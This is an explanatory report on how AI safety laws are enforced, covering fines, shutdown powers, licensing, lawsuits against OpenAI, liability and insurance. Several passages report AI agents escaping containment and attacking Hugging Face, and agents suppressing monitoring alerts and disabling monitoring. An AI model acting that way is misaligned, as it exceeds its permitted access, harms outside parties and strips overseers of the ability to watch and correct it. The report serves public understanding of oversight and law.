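This company earns $1 million about every 13 minutes. To cancel the gain, California would need to prove 219 separate violations and New York would need to prove 74, even if the company were certain to pay every penalty.

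A Senate bill would instead fine companies by the day. Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced it on 24 September 2026, and it would allow civil penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies*. A daily fine gives a company a reason to correct a violation quickly. But at the maximum rate, fines for a single violation would total only $5 million after 20 days and would take almost two and a half years to reach $219 million.

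The EU's 18% is harder to reach than it looks, because a company pays only if the regulator discovers the violation, the regulator then decides to act, and the courts uphold its decision. Suppose the chances of these three steps are 50%, 60% and 70%. Multiplied together, they mean the company pays 21% of the time, which is just enough. If the chance of discovery falls to 40%, the company pays about 17% of the time, and breaking the law is profitable again.

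Regulators also rarely impose the maximum. In July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under another law, the Digital Markets Act, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026). That was well under 1% of the annual revenue of Google's parent company. A fine of 0.5% of turnover for the imaginary developer would be $200 million, less than the company had gained, even if it was certain to pay.

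The calculation leaves out several factors. Some customers would buy the model 20 days later anyway, so the true gain might be much smaller than $219 million, or larger if a rival would have used the time to win those customers permanently. A public violation can damage a company's reputation, especially with governments and banks, and after a second offence the regulator may be stricter and the fine larger. Many executives also obey laws because they are laws. OpenAI held back a flagship model in 2026 although no fine forced it to. The calculation is therefore more useful for estimating how much the law deters a company that is tempted to violate it than for predicting what every company will do.

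A court order can deter a developer better than a fine because its cost grows with the value of the model. If a judge orders the developer to withdraw the imaginary model until it completes the missing test, the developer loses about $11 million a day. After 20 days it has lost everything it gained by not complying. If the developer thinks there is only a 50% chance of such an order, the withdrawal would need to last at least 40 days to cancel out the expected gain.

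The simplest improvement to the state laws would be a maximum fine based on revenue, as in the EU, but the states would have to coordinate. If California, New York and Illinois each adopted a 3% maximum, one bad release could lead to US fines of up to 9% of a company's revenue, in addition to any European fines. The states could agree that each would take into account any fines the others had already imposed for the same conduct.

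### Who could stop a dangerous model?

Fines come after a violation, often years later. If a model is about to cause serious harm, someone needs the power to stop it. One such power exists in Europe, and two American proposals would create others.

| | EU AI Act | California's November plan | Anthropic's draft bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | European Commission | State officials | A federal judge in Washington, D.C., at the Commerce Department's request |
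| When | In extreme cases | Compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat, or a serious risk of losing human control | A foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 people dead or seriously injured |
| What they can do | Restrict, withdraw or recall a model | Order the developer to halt the model | Block the model's release or use |
| Judge's role | Reviews the decision if the company challenges it | Reviews the order after it takes effect | Must approve the order first |
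| Status | In force since August 2026 | Recommendation | Private draft |

The European power is the only one that exists, but it mainly concerns the European market. If the Commission recalls a model, European customers lose access to it. A recall has no effect on a model without customers, such as the research model that OpenAI was testing when its agents broke into Hugging Face. The Commission can ask a developer to reduce the risk in other ways, and Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. But enforcing such a request against a laboratory in San Francisco would take longer than stopping sales in Europe.

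California is better placed to reach that laboratory, because OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there. According to UA.News, an order under the November plan would take effect immediately, and the developer could then ask a court for a temporary injunction. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the threat, and cancel the order once the imminent danger had passed. For example, they might first tell a company to cut its agents' internet access, and have the model switched off for everyone only if that failed. CalMatters reports that the power is meant for cases where a company refuses to contain a system itself.

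Under Anthropic's draft, the threat would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, according to Baker Botts. No federal agency except the Commerce Department could suspend a model. The law firm notes that no incident disclosed so far has caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. The power could still be useful because a judge would consider possible future harm, but it would be hard to persuade a judge that a new kind of attack will pass the threshold if no earlier attack has come close.

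The main argument for California's version is that it is faster than going to court. Judges can act within hours in an emergency, but government lawyers first have to gather evidence and explain it to a judge who may not know what a model's weights are. Faster legal procedures would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, however, because OpenAI learned of its agents' role only after the attack had ended. A shutdown power is useful only if good monitoring and prompt reports reveal the danger in time.

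Anthropic's version protects better against mistakes and abuse. An official could misread a test result and cut off hospitals, banks and government offices that rely on a model, or could stop a model to punish its developer for criticising the governor. Anthropic has an interest in making its models hard to stop, but the worry about abuse is reasonable.

How much proof officials should need depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do. Suppose stopping all of the imaginary developer's models costs it $110 million a day in revenue, and a judge would take three days to decide. Wrongly stopping the models until then would cost about $330 million. If waiting would allow $10 billion in damage in a real emergency, acting immediately is worthwhile when the chance of that damage is above about 3.3%. Counting customers' losses would raise this threshold, and a threat to many lives would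 lower it. Officials often won't know the chance to within a factor of ten, which is the strongest reason to have somebody else check their estimate quickly.

A sensible compromise would let a named official issue a written order, with reasons, that takes effect immediately and expires after 72 hours unless a judge extends it. The state could act before harm occurred, but it couldn't keep a company closed for weeks on one person's judgement. The order should be made public within days, since an official who has to defend a decision openly is less likely to make it for political reasons.

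A company must also be technically able to carry out a legal order to shut down a model. California's plan would require companies to develop and verify procedures for shutting down their models, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies also need to practice these procedures. OpenAI was still finding a running version of its research model nine days after it learned who had attacked Hugging Face. Even with practice, a company can't shut down copies of a model that others run from published or stolen weights.

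### Should developers need a licence?

Under a system of fines, the regulator has to find evidence and prove a violation. Licensing, like a safety case, puts the burden of proof on the company, which is attractive for harms that no fine could repair. Licensing also makes information requests much more effective, because a company that wants a license has a strong reason to answer them.

According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a proposed state ballot measure would set up a commission to review AI companies' plans for dealing with safety risks, loss of human control and job losses, and to issue, modify or revoke annual certifications. Companies would give notice before expanding what their AI could do, and the commission could delay the expansion in limited circumstances. Registration fees and annual assessments would pay for the commission's work. The measure also includes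 emergency orders and criminal penalties.

Another argument for a licence is that governments may control releases anyway, without rules. Earlier in 2026, the White House asked Anthropic not to give more customers access to Mythos, its most capable model at the time, apparently because of worries about hacking and a shortage of computing power. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* points out that the White House had no specific authority to block the model and no threshold for doing so. Anthropic could in theory have refused, but that might have damaged its relationship with the government. Dean Ball, the former White House adviser, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime". Under a law, companies would at least know what they had to prove and be able to appeal.

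Critics of licensing worry that it would protect the companies that already have licences. A large developer can earn money from its older models while it waits for approval, but a start-up with one product can't. Regulators may also come to depend on the companies they supervise for information and future jobs. And while the tests remain poor, a licensing office would have to refuse almost everyone or accept weak evidence, as would an agency that demands safety cases.

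Waiting can also be expensive. A 90-day review would cost the imaginary developer nearly $1 billion in sales of its new model. The review might still be worth that much if it reduced the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one percentage point. But if reviewers would notice only half of the dangerous models, the chance of disaster without a review would have to be at least 2% to allow that reduction. Supporters and critics of licensing therefore disagree partly about how likely a catastrophe is and partly about whether officials could recognise a dangerous model.

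A less drastic method could be modelled on American merger law. Companies that plan a large merger notify the government and then usually wait 30 days, and they can go ahead if the government doesn't object. A developer of the most capable models could do the same before releasing a model or using it widely inside the company. The regulator would have a chance to read the test results first, but it could not block a model merely by being too busy to reply. Once the tests are good enough, Congress or the states could require full licences to address particular dangers, such as help with biological weapons.

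California's November plan would license auditors instead of developers. Revoking a careless auditor's licence is easier than closing a frontier developer, because another auditor can take over the work, while closing the developer would cut off a service to millions of customers and might put thousands of employees out of work. However, punishing the auditor does little to a developer that caused the problem, so the state would still need strong powers over developers.

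### Has anyone enforced these laws?

In its first year, SB 53 led to public accusations but no publicly known fine. The first came in February 2026, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it had classed as a "high" risk for cybersecurity. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that under OpenAI's framework this rating required special safeguards against deception and sabotage by the model, and that OpenAI had released it without them.

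OpenAI denied breaking the law. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the company said that those safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have it. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said that it had clarified the meaning in the safety report it published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him.

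OpenAI's reading may be right, but the case shows how much a company gains by interpreting its own rules. OpenAI explained the condition about autonomy on the same day it needed to rely on it. It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure autonomy and had relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. A regulator could have asked for those tests and for earlier internal documents showing how the company had understood the rule. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so outsiders still don't know whether any regulator asked for this evidence.

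The Midas Project made further allegations against OpenAI in September, according to Capital's *OpenAI, acuzată că a încălcat de mai multe ori legea AI*, which cites Fortune. OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, sets out risk levels from one to three for each of four categories: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The group could not find these levels in the reports on the GPT-5.6 preview, the full GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI said it complied with the law and had assessed the models under its separate Preparedness Framework. The Midas Project replied that the Preparedness Framework has no separate category for loss of control.

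OpenAI may have assigned the levels even if they are missing from a public report. A regulator could find out with a single request for dated records of the levels. If the company has none, and each of the three releases counts as one violation, the maximum fine would be $3 million.

In November, after the attack on Hugging Face, California sued OpenAI under general laws on unfair business practices and public nuisance, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

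The EU's AI Office sent its first binding information requests in late August 2026, less than a month after the Commission's enforcement powers under the AI Act took effect. Virkkunen confirmed to Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that this was the first use of those powers. According to Mondaq, one of two sets of requests asked developers of advanced models about safety, security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

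The requests were a good start because they covered the practices that had failed in July and went to Chinese as well as American companies. But a request doesn't establish that anyone broke the law. In October the Commission was still reviewing the replies and had not named the companies. Models on the market before August 2025 have extra time to comply, so the Commission has to check a model's release date before deciding which duties apply.

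### Are there enough people to enforce them?

On 17 November 2026, before the RAISE Act had taken effect, New York Attorney General Letitia James announced the AI Safety, Standards, Enforcement, and Transparency (ASSET) Unit, which will lead enforcement of the law. It appears to be the first state enforcement team devoted solely to AI, according to Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026). The unit was still hiring lawyers in late November.

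The unit will have plenty of other work. Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) lists data privacy, digital scams and online safety among the unit's priorities, and the unit will also advise investigators elsewhere in the attorney general's office. A case about a chatbot that harmed a child will often seem more urgent than one about a missing risk assessment, and will be easier to explain to a jury.

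The number of investigators affects whether fines deter violations. If a regulator can properly investigate only two of every ten violations, a company's chance of being fined for any one of them is at most 20%. If the regulator loses three in ten of the cases it brings, that chance falls to 14%, and even the EU's maximum fine would not deter the imaginary developer.

Informants can help a small team of investigators choose the right cases, and one email from an engineer may save them months of reading documents. New York's attorney general has opened a confidential portal for workers at AI companies, and Mondaq's *What AI Companies Need To Know About NY AG’s Whistleblower Push* predicts that it will bring in more complaints.

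Lawyers can prove that a report was late, but they need engineers to judge whether GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy, or whether a company's monitoring should have caught an escaping agent. New York will get some help from the new research centre at Binghamton University, which has $55 million in donations and capital, according to The Paypers. The Commission can consult a scientific panel of 60 experts and is preparing its own secure test environments so that it won't have to accept developers' results on trust.

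Those resources compare well with a typical state office's, but companies with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can hire far more lawyers and engineers for a single case. California, New York and Illinois have similar laws and will often investigate the same few companies. They should share a technical team, paid for by a levy on large developers, so that each state doesn't have to recruit its own specialists. The team would also keep its knowledge when elected officials leave, which matters because 13 new state attorneys general take office in January 2027.

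## Can lawsuits and insurance enforce safety practices?

Lawsuits can already enforce some safety practices, because general laws against misleading or endangering the public apply to AI companies. Lawsuits give much weaker protection against a catastrophe, because it could cost more than any developer owns. Insurers make some other industries safer by refusing to cover careless companies, but many insurers are trying to avoid covering AI risks altogether.

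### How general law reaches an AI company

In 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said that OpenAI already had to obey antitrust, consumer protection and criminal law. He left it to the company to decide how to make ChatGPT safe (The San Francisco Standard, *California puts OpenAI on notice about ‘serious concerns’ with ChatGPT’s safety*, 2025). Three kinds of legal claim matter most for safety practices.

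| Claim | What the plaintiff has to show | How it might apply in the virus example |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | The company's statements were likely to mislead the public | The developer advertised that outsiders test every model, but skipped the outside test |
| Public nuisance | The company's conduct harms a community or many people, and the harm outweighs its social value | The developer tested the model on computers from which it could reach hospitals |
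| Negligence | The company failed to take reasonable care and so injured someone | The developer ignored the score of 46, and the model then helped someone make people ill |

The law on deception can make a voluntary promise enforceable. No American law requires a company to say that its staff watch test agents around the clock, but a state can sue a company that falsely says so. This works better for descriptions of current practice than for promises about the future. Anthropic announced that it was dropping its pledge to pause, so it would be hard to argue that the change deceived anyone. A company that signed the White House accord and falsely told customers that it had an independent auditor would be taking a serious legal risk, although nobody can enforce the accord itself.

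Transformer's *SB 53 might actually pass* points out that promises also matter in negligence cases, because published safety policies can help judges and juries decide what counts as "reasonable care". If four of five leading developers run a biology test before release, the fifth will struggle to explain why it didn't, even if it never promised to run one.

Florida has made both kinds of claim against OpenAI. Four of its ten counts are for deceptive or unfair practices and two are for negligence, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI*. Its case, like those of several other states, is about harm to ChatGPT's users.

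A prudent lawyer will therefore tell a developer to promise only what it can prove it does. The advice is good if it leads the company to check whether its monitoring works, but it also gives the company another reason, besides SB 53's penalties, to word its promises vaguely.

### California's case against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. No court has yet tested his allegations.

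Bonta's first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it ran its experiments under strict control and constant oversight. It also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped, broke its internal policies and kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards were too weak. OpenAI's timeline of missed warnings supports part of this, but the court will still have to decide whether the company's public statements were misleading.

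The second claim is public nuisance. California argues that unsafe testing threatens businesses, public institutions and internet users, and that this potential harm outweighs the tests' social value, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026). This claim looks harder to prove because most of the people it concerns have faced a risk, not an injury. If it succeeds, though, it will be more useful for preventing disasters, since a judge could order changes before anyone gets hurt.

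Some of Bonta's evidence comes from OpenAI. He points out that the company had warned of AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade, which helps him argue that the attack was foreseeable. He also cites its disclosure in October that agents working inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and turn monitoring off, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Using such disclosures in court is legitimate, but it may lead other companies to publish less.

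Bonta wants the court to:

- order OpenAI to change how it works, including by introducing monitoring systems and secure test environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026);
- make it return money or property that it gained through unfair competition;
- make it surrender any profits from the alleged misconduct;
- fine each defendant $2,500 for each violation.

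The size of the fine depends on how the court counts violations. If the court counted each of 80 incidents once against each defendant, the total would be $400,000. If it instead found that OpenAI had misled a million Californians and counted each of them, the total would be $5 billion. The profits are also hard to calculate, because OpenAI never sold the research model that took part in the attack.

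OpenAI says the state has singled it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. It also points to its published reports, its stronger safeguards and a new framework for recognising when agents depart from their instructions. The argument that other labs share the problem could help OpenAI if the court thinks nobody yet knows how to contain such agents reliably. It could also hurt OpenAI, because a well-known danger is easier to foresee.

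Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, says that the case could lead a judge to order better monitoring and other safeguards, and that the exchange of evidence before trial could produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, adds that the public may learn much less if the two sides settle. The evidence could be valuable because the state and OpenAI disagree about how much the company has disclosed. Bonta accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation, while the company says that it briefed his office several times and has found no other incident as severe as the attack on Hugging Face.

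The title page of the complaint cites the Unfair Competition Law and the nuisance statute, but not SB 53. SB 53 could still matter, because a company that breaks another statute may also commit an "unlawful" practice under the Unfair Competition Law. Bonta's reasons are not publicly known, but he may have relied on general law partly because SB 53's reporting duty probably covers few of the break-ins. OpenAI asked California in August to add stronger cybersecurity duties throughout development, according to Fortune (2026). General law also lets courts issue orders and make a company surrender profits, which could affect OpenAI more than SB 53's modest fines.

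### A suit against five developers, and a federal inquiry

In the same month, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business. They allege in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* that the companies have no reliable way to control their models and no realistic plan to prevent harm. They are asking for a court order, not damages. Much of their evidence is executives' own warnings, such as the estimate by Anthropic's Dario Amodei that there is a 25% chance AI's future goes "really, really badly". Their case is probably weaker than California's. Private plaintiffs under this law generally have to show that they lost money or property, but the attorney general does not. A judge may also hesitate to decide a question for a whole industry while legislators are still debating it.

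The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces a national ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, is also investigating the industry. An official confirmed the inquiry to Reuters on 30 September. Myrow links the inquiry to the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported that it began before OpenAI disclosed its role in the attack. The FTC could act against companies outside California, though Myrow warns that such investigations can take years. Fifteen other states have told OpenAI to preserve its records of the attack, so more lawsuits may follow.

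### Liability as a reason to be careful

If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a financial reason to prevent that harm, and no official has to decide which precautions are best. Suppose better containment would cost a developer $30 million a year and cut the yearly chance of a $2 billion accident from 3% to 1%. The developer would save an average of $40 million a year in damages, so it would pay for the containment. But if victims could prove who was responsible only half the time, the developer would save only $20 million a year in damages, and it would be financially better off without the containment.

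It is often hard to prove that an AI model contributed to a harm. Someone who grows a dangerous virus might have used two AI models, a textbook and help from a friend, and might have destroyed the records. Even with the records, a court would have to decide whether he could have succeeded without the model in question.

Liability also fails for catastrophes because a company can't pay more than it owns. Anthropic had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September 2026, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). It had also committed to about $895.4 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing. Suppose a company with that much cash has a model with a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $5 trillion in damage, and a $1 billion safeguard would halve that chance. The safeguard would reduce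 expected damage by $2.5 billion, but if the company could pay out only $131.8 billion, its expected payout would fall by only about $66 million.

| Who bears the loss | Largest possible loss | Average saving from the safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Society as a whole | $5 trillion | $2.5 billion |
| The company, if it can lose only its cash | $131.8 billion | About $66 million |
| The company, if it can lose its whole value at the offering price | About $1.1 trillion | About $550 million |

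Society would gain from the safeguard, but the company would lose money on it either way. Larger damages awards would not help, because the company would already have lost everything. Its executives might still buy it because they don't want to kill anyone.

Courts also award damages only after the harm has happened. SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom vetoed, would have made developers liable for catastrophic harm. Transformer calls this the bill's most controversial provision, and SB 53 left it out. Liability might have made developers more careful day to day, but it would not have solved the problem in the table.

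### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this problem in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse, the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer risked, so the developer would pay while it still had money.

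For example, suppose a careless way of running agents creates a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of a $5 trillion catastrophe and a 1 in 10 chance of a smaller accident that costs a victim $50 million. The risk of catastrophe costs society an average of $5 billion a year. The smaller accident happens about once in ten years, so to make the developer bear that cost, the court would have to add $50 billion to the damages each time, which a company with Anthropic's cash could pay.

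American courts would probably not approve such an award. The Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive damages should rarely exceed nine times the victim's compensation. That ratio would limit them here to $450 million, less than a hundredth of the amount needed. Courts also usually reserve punitive damages for malicious or reckless conduct, a condition that Weil wants to drop.

Juries would also struggle to set the right award, because nobody knows the chance of a catastrophe precisely. If it were 1 in 10,000 instead, the right award would be $5 billion, and a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures. Large awards would also give developers a strong reason to hide near misses. And a catastrophe might come without a smaller accident first, or after one that caused no loss a court could measure.

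Weil's central idea still seems sound, because near misses are the best opportunity to penalise a careless company before a disaster. A legislature could apply it more easily than a jury by setting fines for serious near misses. The fines would rise with the danger and fall sharply if the developer reported the incident promptly. An agency with its own engineers could then estimate the danger the same way for every company.

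### Could insurers set the rules?

An insurer loses money when a customer has an accident, so it can demand precautions before covering them, as the nuclear operators' mutual insurer did. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* notes that businesses routinely refuse to work with uninsured suppliers, so many activities that nobody will insure are effectively prohibited. An insurer of AI developers could, for example, require a tested isolation system and charge less to a company whose model weights had SL3 protection.

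Many insurers have so far excluded AI from their coverage. By mid-2026 they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Some new AI-specific policies cover only a named model for a declared purpose, and others exclude systems that the customer can't explain. A developer testing an experimental model that it doesn't fully understand would struggle to qualify for either.

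Insurers have two good reasons for caution. Econofact explains that they lack reliable records of past losses from which to set a price. They also fear that many customers will suffer losses at once. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses for $10 million each, and each has a 1% chance of a total loss every year. If the losses are independent, the insurer pays for about ten a year, or $100 million, and very rarely for more than 20. If all 1,000 businesses use the same AI model and fail together, the average is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in most years and then owes $10 billion in a single year, which could bankrupt it.

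As a result, developers have little insurance for their size. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cover of about $300 million for emerging AI risks, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*. *Insurers balk at paying out huge settlements for claims against AI firms* cites a person familiar with the policy who said the true figure was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering setting aside investors' money to pay claims. That might satisfy some plaintiffs, but it would remove the outside insurer who might have insisted on better safeguards.

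Even an insurer willing to cover AI companies would have too little incentive to prevent the worst accidents. If it has sold $300 million of cover, it loses the same amount whether the damage is $300 million or $3 trillion. It would therefore pay for inspections that prevent fairly common losses, but would gain little from preventing rare disasters.

Anthropic warned in its IPO filing that no single insurer, "and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", may have enough capacity or expertise for a catastrophic AI incident, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Raises Big Insurance Question*. The warning doesn't show that a catastrophe is likely, because companies list many unlikely dangers in such filings, and an expert quoted in CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* says long lists are common. But it fits what insurers say about their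 own capacity, and Anthropic had no obvious reason to make itself look harder to insure.

A legislature could require developers to buy a minimum amount of insurance, perhaps with the government covering losses above it. This would give insurers a reason to hire engineers and inspect test environments. The government would have to charge for its share of the risk and set its own safety conditions, or taxpayers would subsidise the most dangerous developers. Insurers would also need better incident records to tell careful developers from careless ones. Officials could provide these by sharing data from the confidential reports that states now collect.
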